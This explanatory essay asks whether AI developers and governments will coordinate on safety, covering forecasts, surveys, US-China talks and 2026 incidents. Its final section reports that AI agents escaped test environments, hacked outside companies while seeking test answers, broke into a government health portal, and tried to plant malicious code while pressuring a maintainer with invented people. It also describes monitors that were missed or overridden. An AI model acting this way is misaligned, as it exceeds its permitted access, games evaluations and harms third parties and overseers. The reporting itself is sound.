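# Will AI developers and states coordinate on safety? The assumptions behind the expectation

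## What does the expectation of coordination on AI safety assume?

Coordination on AI safety means that two or more parties limit what they do with AI because the others do too. The arrangement can rest on habit, a promise, a law or a treaty. The parties are mainly the frontier developers, which are the companies that train the most capable AI models (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among them), and the governments that could regulate them, above all those of the United States and China. Each would have to show restraint by giving up speed or capability for the sake of safety. A mild form of restraint is pacing, which means advancing AI more slowly than one could so that safety work and institutions keep up.

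Many people who think advanced AI could end in catastrophe also expect developers and states to coordinate once the danger becomes serious, because almost nobody wants a disaster. AI is a shared hazard, meaning that one party's actions create a risk of disaster that all parties bear. But a party that slows down bears all the losses from slowing and gets only part of the benefit, so each is tempted to be a free rider, benefiting from others' restraint without slowing down itself. AI development may also be a race, a contest in which the reward for finishing first is large enough to tempt parties to cut safety. Under these conditions, restraint lasts only if it is an equilibrium, a pattern of choices from which no party gains by departing alone. Whether restraint is an equilibrium depends on facts that hopeful forecasters mostly leave unstated.

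### The expectation in forecasts and offers

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a hundred years. He defines such a catastrophe as the loss of humanity's long-term potential, which need not involve extinction. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he broke the estimate into a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that, if they do, they lose control of their future.

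Ord's one in ten estimate for AI reflects how he expects humanity to respond, as well as how dangerous the technology is. He writes in the book that his estimates already include "the possibility that we get our act together", and that they would have been substantially higher had he assumed business as usual. He puts the total risk from all sources at one in six, and compares the situation to Russian roulette. Humanity was heading for a game with two bullets in the gun, and he thinks it will take one out before pulling the trigger. Two bullets in six chambers make one in three, so the expected response halves the total risk. The comparison is not about AI in particular, but if the same halving held there, the risk from AI would be one in five without the response. Ord's allowance covers efforts of any kind, including safety research as well as agreements, so the book does not show how much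 of the reduction has to come from coordination.

Low estimates from other forecasters are ambiguous in a similar way. Ord later noted that cuts in emissions lowered the risk from climate change itself, while better knowledge of how the climate reacts to carbon only changed what scientists believed about the risk. Someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 2% may be counting on a vigorous response, including restraint, or may just think the technology is fairly safe even if nobody holds back.

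In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord had reservations about assuming that people would act together to prevent extinction. The interviewer put to him the philosopher Will MacAskill's argument that, with eight billion people alive and almost none of them wanting everyone to die, people would surely make the effort if the end looked imminent. Ord granted that this counted for something. But he pointed out that Britain, with about 1% of the world's people, gets only about 1% of the benefit of any risk it removes, so it might underinvest by a factor of 100, even without counting the benefit to future generations. He also saw governments spending decades telling each other "You go first" on climate change, where the science is far clearer.

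By the summer of 2026 Ord sounded more hopeful. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin 2026), he argued that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He thinks sceptics assume that the danger will stay as abstract as it is now, whereas leaders close to the threshold will be able to see it in what existing systems do. He said the key obstacle is verification, which means checking whether a party keeps a commitment without relying on its word. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his team went further and wrote such a deal into a scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the two countries strike a verified bargain and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years. The scenario is a recommendation, though, and Kokotajlo gives separate odds for what will happen.

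Companies have also stated the expectation, with conditions. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Favaro and Clark, described how far AI systems had taken over the company's own research and warned of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. It said that the option to slow or pause frontier development would be good for the world. It added that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if systems existed to verify that other developers at or near the frontier had done the same. This is a company's forecast of its own conduct, which is weaker than a promise, and it depends on verification systems that nobody has built. The piece also said that one company could begin a pause alone at once, but that this would accomplish much less, since it would mostly change who the front-runner is.

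Seven weeks later, on 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier developers published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, that competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that they did not demand a stop or a pause. Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog* recalls that a 2023 open letter had demanded a six-month pause.

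The list had 1,134 signers on the day of publication, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). By early August it had 1,324 (Willison, 2026), including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduced an early count by company: 546 from Anthropic (9.8% of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 from Google, including DeepMind (1.9%). Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, was conspicuously missing. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

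This shows less agreement than one might infer from the numbers, because the drafters chose words that people with very different fears could sign. thezvi praised them for that. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence would probably destroy humanity, complained in the same place that "emerging risks" could mean anything from a troublesome hacking incident to human extinction.

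### What "we will slow down if it gets dangerous" leaves out

A sentence of this kind leaves at least four questions unanswered: who notices the danger, who decides that it is bad enough, who else must stop, and how quickly all of this has to happen.

Experts can agree that AI laboratories should pause without agreeing on when or how. In an older poll of 51 experts, cited in *Coordinated Pausing*, 93% thought that laboratories should pause if "sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". But two experts who both said yes could disagree about which capabilities are sufficiently dangerous, who should detect them, and whether a laboratory should stop when its competitor has found nothing. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that "we may have to pace the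 rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He could have meant OpenAI, the industry or the world, and in each case different people would have to make a different decision.

Anthropic has stated these assumptions more explicitly than most. Favaro and Clark wrote that a credible pause needs several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and that somebody has to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The verification regime of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped a class of missiles, rested on decades of building infrastructure and trust, and they do not think there are decades to do the same for AI. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI's leaders expected that AI systems might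 be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028.

### Three routes and five premises

Restraint could come about in three ways. Frontier developers could restrain themselves, either separately or through a joint commitment. A government could impose restraint on the companies in its own country. Or rival states could reach an agreement that each enforces at home. Progress on one route can help another (the July signers wanted the US government to start work that would lead to an international arrangement), but each depends on different people taking different actions.

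Underneath lie five premises, claims that must hold on at least one route if the expectation is to come true:

1. **The parties see the same danger.** Before a catastrophe, the people whose restraint matters judge the danger grave enough and near enough to justify giving up speed. Estimates that stay far apart among leaders who have the same evidence would count against this.
2. **They hold back although rivals might not.** Some parties accept a real loss of speed, money or rank while unsure whether others will match it. A record of companies or states dropping their restraint whenever a competitor advances would count against it.
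3. **Others can check their promises.** Outsiders can detect a breakout, a secret or sudden advance by a party that had agreed to hold back. They can also do so early enough to leave a response window, the time between detecting the breakout and the moment when no answer can work any more. Much depends here on compute, the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. If a party could hide a dangerous training run from inspectors, the premise would fail.
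4. **Holdouts and laggards comply, or others can contain them.** A holdout refuses to join an agreement. A laggard is behind the leaders and may gain by advancing while they wait. The premise is in trouble if either can reach the dangerous level soon after the leaders stop, whatever pressure the leaders apply.
5. **Governments can act before a dangerous model is in use.** The base rate bears on this one, that is, how often states have acted in time in a defined set of comparable past cases. The natural comparisons are dual-use technologies, which have both valuable peaceful uses and dangerous ones. A low base rate, or laws that regularly take longer to pass than models take to build, would count against the premise.

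| Premise | Companies restrain themselves | One government binds its companies | Rival states agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Same danger | Yes: the leading developers | Yes: that government | Yes: each government |
| 2. Holding back under doubt | Yes: each company | Yes: the state, towards foreign rivals | In part: each side's limits depend on the other's |
| 3. Checking | Yes: between competitors | Yes, with legal powers to inspect | Yes, across borders |
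| 4. Holdouts and laggards | Yes: at home and abroad | Yes: foreign developers | Yes: third countries |
| 5. Timely government | Only for legal permission | Yes | Yes: at least two governments |

A national law shifts the second premise from companies to the state, because it binds the companies' domestic competitors as well but requires the state to accept that foreign developers will carry on. A treaty eases that worry but makes compliance much harder to check. Companies that agree among themselves may still need a government to confirm that competition law allows them to coordinate. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that uncertainty about antitrust rules already discourages laboratories from working together on safety, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. Every route needs the fourth premise. How likely a route is to succeed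 depends on how its premises combine, since a failure in one can make another more or less likely.

### The case against coordinating

Some critics say only that coordination will not happen. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* treats the June proposal as an extremely complex kind of arms control and includes a section on why the race cannot slow down. This is a forecast about whether the premises will hold, so the evidence for and against the premises also applies to it. Other critics think the parties should not coordinate even if they could.

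One reason is that if the most careful developers, or the democracies, are ahead, a general slowdown may hand their advantage to somebody worse. People who favour pacing take this concern seriously too. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) argues that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, but also that not building the technology at all may simply place it in the hands of authoritarian powers. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord responds to the ambitious version of the strategy of keeping a lead, in which a country reaches superintelligence first and uses it to disarm its rival. He argues that if China saw that its nuclear deterrent was about to become worthless, it would have a strong incentive to strike first. This seems right, but it doesn't rule out a modest version, in which the leader keeps a lead of some months and uses that time for safety when the dangerous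 stage arrives. That version depends on the leader actually using the time this way. thezvi doubts that developers will often be willing to "burn the lead" in full, which is again a doubt about the second premise.

Others would rather adapt to harms as they come. Improve the News Foundation's *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause frontier development* summarises their argument that defences against misuse need hands-on experience, that a pause cuts that experience off, and that regulating what nobody has built yet is backwards. President Trump's view that AI needs no regulation, which Noah (2026) calls foolish in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, leads to the same approach in practice. Adapting has some historical support. Ord told Wiblin that people met weak versions of cars and guns first and learned from harms they could manage. He worries that AI might make five years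 of progress in one and skip the intermediate failures. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether capabilities will rise gradually enough for small accidents to come before large ones.

Restraint might also do harm. Ord prefers a moratorium, a ban that stays until society finds a compelling case for lifting it, to a pause that ends by default. But he concedes that compute could accumulate during a moratorium, leaving many actors just below the threshold and ready to race when it ends. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison (2026) quoted in June, objects to the concentration of power and would open self-improving AI to as many people as possible. As a test for those who want a slowdown, he proposed that the laboratory with the best model stop using it for frontier research while letting everyone else have access, and he said Anthropic had chosen the opposite.

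Some critics also suspect that pacing protects the companies already in front. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, wrote that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat", and noted how fast Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had agreed with Amodei. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing the race. Karpf accepts that a commercial race to the bottom makes the risks worse, but he objects to letting the industry police itself. Noah likewise wants regulation that Anthropic and OpenAI do not write. A self-interested motive would not make the danger smaller, but it does affect who will join, because a pause that binds every company equally also freezes their ranking. A company in fourth place therefore has a reason to refuse,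 however dangerous it believes AI to be.

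## Do AI developers and governments see the same danger?

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies have raced each other ever since. They could do both because they had agreed only that a catastrophe was possible and that preventing it mattered. The first premise requires much more, that they see a danger serious enough to slow down for.

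### What a shared view of the danger consists of

Two parties can disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, how likely one is, what would cause it, who would suffer, and what anyone should do. Their agreement that a catastrophe is possible is weak evidence that they see the same danger, since someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can agree with someone who puts it at one in two. Likelihood matters more, because a leader who believes the risk is 1% may well accept it for the sake of new medicines and economic growth.

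AI could be dangerous in many ways. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk, condensed from 1,725 entries in 74 earlier frameworks. Three dangers matter most for coordination: misuse, where someone uses AI to attack others; loss of control, where an AI system acts against people's wishes and nobody can stop it; and a rival's use of AI to dominate everyone else. A government that fears misuse will want to keep strong models away from criminals, but it needn't object to building them. A government that fears loss of control has a reason to want nobody to build them yet, while one that fears a rival's dominance has a reason to build them first.

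Who suffers in a catastrophe also depends on its cause. Analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) pointed out that extinction would devastate both China and the United States, and that terrorists armed with AI could attack either country. But if one country dominated the other, it would be a catastrophe only for the dominated country.

Suppose that governments A and B each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. A thinks a superintelligent system would be equally likely to escape control whoever built it. B trusts its own engineers to keep the risk down to 5%, but puts it at 35% if A builds the system, because it thinks A is careless or would use the system for conquest. B also thinks each side is equally likely to build it first, so its overall estimate is the average of 5% and 35%, or 20%. Both governments would give a pollster the same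 answer, but A can't make itself safer by speeding up, so it wants everyone to stop. B believes that every ten percentage points it adds to its chance of building the system first cut the risk by three points, so its fear leads it to speed up. B would still prefer that both sides halt, which would bring the risk to zero, but only if it could be sure that A had halted.

Two governments that both reason like A could still fail to act on that reasoning. Each must also believe that the other sees the danger, that the other knows it sees the danger too, and so on, which game theorists call common knowledge. Suppose each government values mutual restraint at 3, racing while the other holds back at 2, a race between both at 1, and holding back alone at 0. Each prefers to hold back if the other does, since 3 is more than 2. If q is the chance that the other side holds back, then holding back is worth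 3q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. So a government should hold back only if q is at least one half. A government that thinks its rival probably doesn't take the danger seriously will race, and a rival that expects this will race as well, even if both fear the danger.

Secret intelligence reports, however alarming, can't solve this problem because the other side doesn't read them. Public statements can help a little. For example, everyone who signed "Pacing the Frontier" could see who else had signed, except those who withheld their names.

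### What the surveys measure

The best evidence on how likely the danger is comes from AI researchers. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. They asked some of them how likely it was that progress in AI would one day cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered, with a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high estimates. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

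These numbers are rather unreliable. Grace and colleagues asked a different group a narrower question, about humans losing control of advanced AI and suffering the same outcome as a result, and the median answer was 10%. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome, so it can't be more likely than all of the ways together. The median most likely doubled because of how the wording directed people's attention. The main question also had no deadline, so a researcher who expected disaster in five years and another who expected it in three hundred could give the same figure, although only the first has an urgent reason to slow down.

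The audience at a public event at Harvard answered an adapted version of the question beforehand. The mean answer was 50.5%, and the median fell in the band from 40% to 60%. These people had chosen to attend an event about existential risk, so their answers don't measure public opinion. The organisers had also added a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded", which may have led people to leave out any response by governments or companies. The same ambiguity makes Ord's estimate of one in ten hard to compare with others.

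In 2024, Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. Among the adults, 51% were more concerned than excited, compared with 15% of the experts. The adults' concern may be about jobs, privacy or loneliness among teenagers rather than catastrophe, but the poll suggests that a politician who wanted to restrain AI companies would find some support.

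In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 models from 33 developers the question from the 2023 survey. The more expensive models, which are typically more capable, gave higher risk estimates. Since the models learned from human writing, their answers are weak evidence about the risk itself, but they could matter if officials start asking models for advice.

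None of these surveys samples the few dozen people whose restraint would matter. Researchers have to infer these people's views from their public statements, which are usually made with an audience in mind.

### What the leaders say

The heads of the leading developers come closest to sharing a view, but each of them combines several fears. When Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic in September 2026, he also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk". He fears both losing control of AI, as government A does, and losing the race, as government B does. Altman, who slowed some of OpenAI's development in the same month, wrote that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." ABC News also quoted a senior safety researcher at Anthropic who put the chance that AI could "kill all humans"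 in the next decade at 10%. Unlike the survey's estimate, this one has a time limit. If Amodei and Altman both held it, they would have a strong reason to slow down, but neither gives a number in the statements quoted here.

The Trump administration has no single position on the danger of AI, so a foreign government would get different answers depending on whom it listened to. The White House called its AI plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race". President Trump told reporters in Ireland in September 2026 that "Whoever wins with AI wins", and he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, speaks of shared risks and runs the AI talks with China. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, supports those talks but wrote that they "cannot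 be allowed to drift toward global governance".

China's government sounds more worried, but it is unclear about what. At the Washington summit in September, Xi Jinping said that AI must always develop "under human control". Stan (2026) noted in *‘Always under human control’* that, in China's account of the talks, Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, which are things people do. "Human control" could mean keeping a system from escaping, or it could mean keeping a powerful technology in the hands of the state. An official could use the phrase sincerely and mean only the second.

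Beijing is clearer about remedies. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). The United States has asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI at all.

The European Union is more specific about causes. Its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models tells developers to assess four risks in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The EU thus treats loss of control as one of several risks that companies should assess and reduce while they keep building models.

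### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments began talks on AI well before the Trump administration took them up. In November 2023, Xi and President Biden agreed to hold the talks, according to Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), and officials met in May 2024. The governments then held no official talks for over two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called this gap remarkable, given the pace of AI and the growing number of incidents.

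China and the United States seem to have wanted different things from their earlier talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had used climate dialogues. The American side, led by the White House's National Security Council and the State Department, treated them as a specialised channel for managing security risks.

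When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to resume government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). American media listed three subjects for the summit: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups. The Wire China noted that neither government had confirmed the list. If the list is right, it is the closest the two governments have come to naming the same dangers, and one of those dangers, unexpected behaviour, is a mild version of loss of control.

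The first US-China session on AI took place in September, during the eighth round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Xi's state visit followed from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own text of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts side by side, and the Chinese wording also appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

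| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

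The difference in name seems trivial, since "super intelligence" is just Trump's preferred term for AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The term can still mislead readers, because a government that agreed to discuss the risks of superintelligence in the usual sense would be admitting a great deal. The United States made no such admission in its text, where the term covers any AI.

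It is more telling that neither text names a risk or commits anyone to limit anything. The dialogue is seventh of eight items on the Chinese list.

The incident channel is the more practical half of the agreement, and some people have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, also found that the White House's text did not define an incident. Seven weeks later, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

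In a speech in New York on the 10th, Bessent said that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. This would have been progress, because a shared test gives both governments the same evidence. On the 16th, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

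In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement in its headline, but BigGo is a news aggregator and did not list the guardrails. It also relayed Trump's remark that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without defining the term.

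The firmest account of a result came on 20 November, when Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than the understanding Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent referred to other safeguards without describing them, and he did not mention shared testing methods or a definition of an incident that day. It is unclear whether officials ever held the November 2026 exchange as a separate session. The leaders planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

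In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were already using in cyberattacks. His reasoning is almost exactly that of government B. He locates the danger in the rival's models and concludes that his own side should stay ahead. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but have also said AI is valuable for global competition, which makes it very difficult for them to "take aggressive action together".

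### Cheap talk and costly signals

How much should Beijing conclude from Bessent's warnings, or Washington from Xi's? Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, whether or not it is sincere. A costly signal is an action that a party would be unlikely to take unless it meant what it said.

Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that Washington truly fears losing control of AI. If Washington would agree to a dialogue 90% of the time whether or not it was worried, Beijing learns nothing about that fear from an agreement, and its estimate should stay at 30%. But if a worried Washington would let foreign inspectors into its data centres 60% of the time, and an unworried one only 10% of the time, Beijing should raise its estimate to 72% when Washington lets them in (0.18 divided by the sum of 0.18 and 0.07).

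A signal cleanly separates worried governments from unworried ones only if it requires a sacrifice that a worried government would make to be believed and an unworried one would not. This is hard to achieve in a race, because an unworried government might sacrifice a lot to make its rival slow down while it carried on. Promises have the same weakness even when mutual restraint would be best for both sides, as in the numerical game above. A government that has already decided to race still does better if the other holds back (2 instead of 1), so it would promise restraint whether or not it planned to race. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about promises in general in 1990.

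Most of what the two governments have exchanged so far required little sacrifice from either. The dialogue binds neither of them. The rule about humans in military decisions is worth having, but generals on both sides presumably want to command their own weapons anyway, and the rule does not slow the development of AI models. The chip restrictions do sacrifice sales and Chinese goodwill, but they signal Washington's fear of China's progress, which gives Beijing no reason to think that Washington would slow down itself. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who expect the restrictions to test the détente between the two countries.

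The incident channel could later provide credible evidence that a government is concerned about the danger. The first government to use it to report a serious failure in one of its own laboratories would be admitting a weakness to its main rival, and possibly revealing what its models can do. Such a report would be hard to explain except by real concern. But a year without reports would be ambiguous, since there might have been no serious failures or no government willing to report one.

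### The precedent of climate change

States have agreed about the danger of climate change about as fully as they ever agree about a danger. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has assessed the science since 1990, and governments approve its summaries line by line, so each one knows what the others have accepted, which is close to common knowledge. Nearly every state joined the UN Framework Convention of 1992, which aims to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". Yet global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60% higher in 2024 than in 1990.

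Governments broadly agreed that climate change was a real danger and on what caused it, but they disagreed about who should pay to limit it. In July 1997 the US Senate resolved, by 95 votes to 0, that the country should not sign a climate treaty that bound only rich countries. Five months later governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which had those terms. The United States never ratified it, and Canada ratified it but announced its withdrawal in 2011. The Paris Agreement of 2015 drew in nearly every country by letting each choose its own target, with no penalty for missing it, though the United States has joined and left it twice.

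The effort still achieved something. Forecasters now project less warming for this century than they did before the Paris Agreement, partly because solar power, wind power and batteries became so cheap that cutting emissions often stopped being a sacrifice. AI has no obvious counterpart yet, such as a way of making models safer that also makes them better or cheaper, so that developers would adopt it whatever their rivals did.

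In some ways, AI should be an easier problem to coordinate on than climate change. Almost everybody emits carbon, but only a handful of companies, most of them in two countries, train the most capable models. A loss of control over AI would also harm everyone, whereas some cold countries may hope to gain from a warmer climate. On the other hand, a country might hope to dominate the world by building advanced AI first, and burning coal first never offered that prospect. Scientists can also measure warming as it happens, while AI researchers still disagree about whether the risk is nearer 1% or 50%.

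So a shared view of the danger is not enough, at least when restraint requires a large sacrifice, and it may not be necessary either. Two governments can want the same rule for different reasons. One that fears terrorists and one that fears its own AI systems might both insist on guarding models against theft and testing them before release. The premise could then hold in a weaker form, with the parties agreeing on an action without agreeing on the danger. The rule about humans in military decisions may be such an agreement, though it does not slow either side down.

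## Do AI accidents bring the parties closer together?

Many people who expect coordination grant that leaders disagree about the danger today, but think an accident will change that. They expect that an AI system will eventually do serious damage, short of a catastrophe, and that seeing it will convince leaders who ignored the arguments. Safety researchers call such an event a warning shot. OpenAI uses the phrase in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its account of how its models broke into another firm's systems.

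### What an accident would have to achieve

An accident will lead the parties to coordinate on safety only if five conditions hold. It must happen before the catastrophe. Somebody must notice it and tell the others. The parties must agree on what caused it. They must also see it as a sign of worse to come, since they have no reason to slow down if it looks like a fault that engineers have already repaired. Finally, their response must fit the danger. For example, a duty to report break-ins is useful, but it wouldn't stop anyone from building a system that nobody can control.

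The size of the accident matters. People easily survive and forget small accidents, while one big enough to frighten every government at once might be too big to recover from. Accidents between these extremes may be both survivable and convincing, but nobody knows how wide that range is. If capabilities jump, as Ord fears they might, the world could go straight from small accidents to one it can't recover from.

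Leaders who interpret an accident the same way may still disagree afterwards. Suppose one leader puts the chance that AI is on course to escape human control at 10%, and another puts it at 1%. An accident then happens that both consider ten times more likely if AI is on that course than if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each leader's odds are multiplied by ten, so the first now puts the chance at 53% and the second at 9%, and the gap between them has grown from 9 points to more than 40. A second accident of the same weight would move them to 92% and 50%, and a third to 99% and 91%.

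So a run of accidents can bring leaders' estimates closer together, as long as each accident adds new evidence. But if the second leader thinks the accidents were just as likely either way, perhaps because she blames a careless company, her estimate stays at 1% however many there are.

### Three incidents in the summer of 2026

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | UK test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 10–13 July | 19 June | 25–28 July |
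| Developer or tester finds out | 19–20 July | By 12 August | 28 July |
| Public disclosure | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | 24 September | 4 August |
| Response | Subpoena from Alabama and full OpenAI report, late August | Australia announces plans for an AI regulator, 10 November | AISI halts the tests on 28 July and later tightens its own rules |

In July, OpenAI's escaped agents hacked companies including Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models could hack, and the agents were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

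OpenAI could have known much sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI also had software that reads its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that if it had been, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

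Altman is the clearest case of someone who changed his position. Axios describes him as a leading proponent of acceleration, but he said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He paused some of OpenAI's training and told reporters at the Capitol that he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow AI development.

Most of the others who spoke up were worried already. In early June, Anthropic had asked for a way to pause together, so the breach can't explain that proposal, though it probably led some employees to sign the statement that came a week after OpenAI's disclosure. Senator Bernie Sanders, a long-standing critic of the industry, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in August to demand a pause. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that the situation had become so dangerous that a laboratory should stop even if no others did.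 thezvi disagreed with Irving in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, but was "a lot less confident about this than I was two weeks ago".

The Australian breach happened earlier and took far longer to come out. On 19 June an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after going back over billions of runs. It told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff first looked at the email the next day, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

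The government therefore learned of the breach 83 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find it, then knew about it for at least 29 days before telling the government. In the meantime, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face breach. The notice came out on 24 July, five weeks after an OpenAI agent had been inside an Australian government system.

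Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. He said it happened on 18 July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), but documents his government released in November date it a month earlier. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the breach a warning about technology "being developed without safeguards".

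On 10 November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator and accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that Australia was already preparing AI laws for 2027 and toughening its language. The breach therefore seems to have strengthened an existing policy rather than prompted a new one. Albanese called the breach's direct effects minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

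The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, leaving them connected to the internet and switching off some of their safety filters. In ten of the runs, models took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) dates the actions to 25–28 July. AISI shut the tests down within an hour of discovering what had happened and published its account a week later. The clearest change afterwards was that AISI's testers must now justify giving a model internet access.

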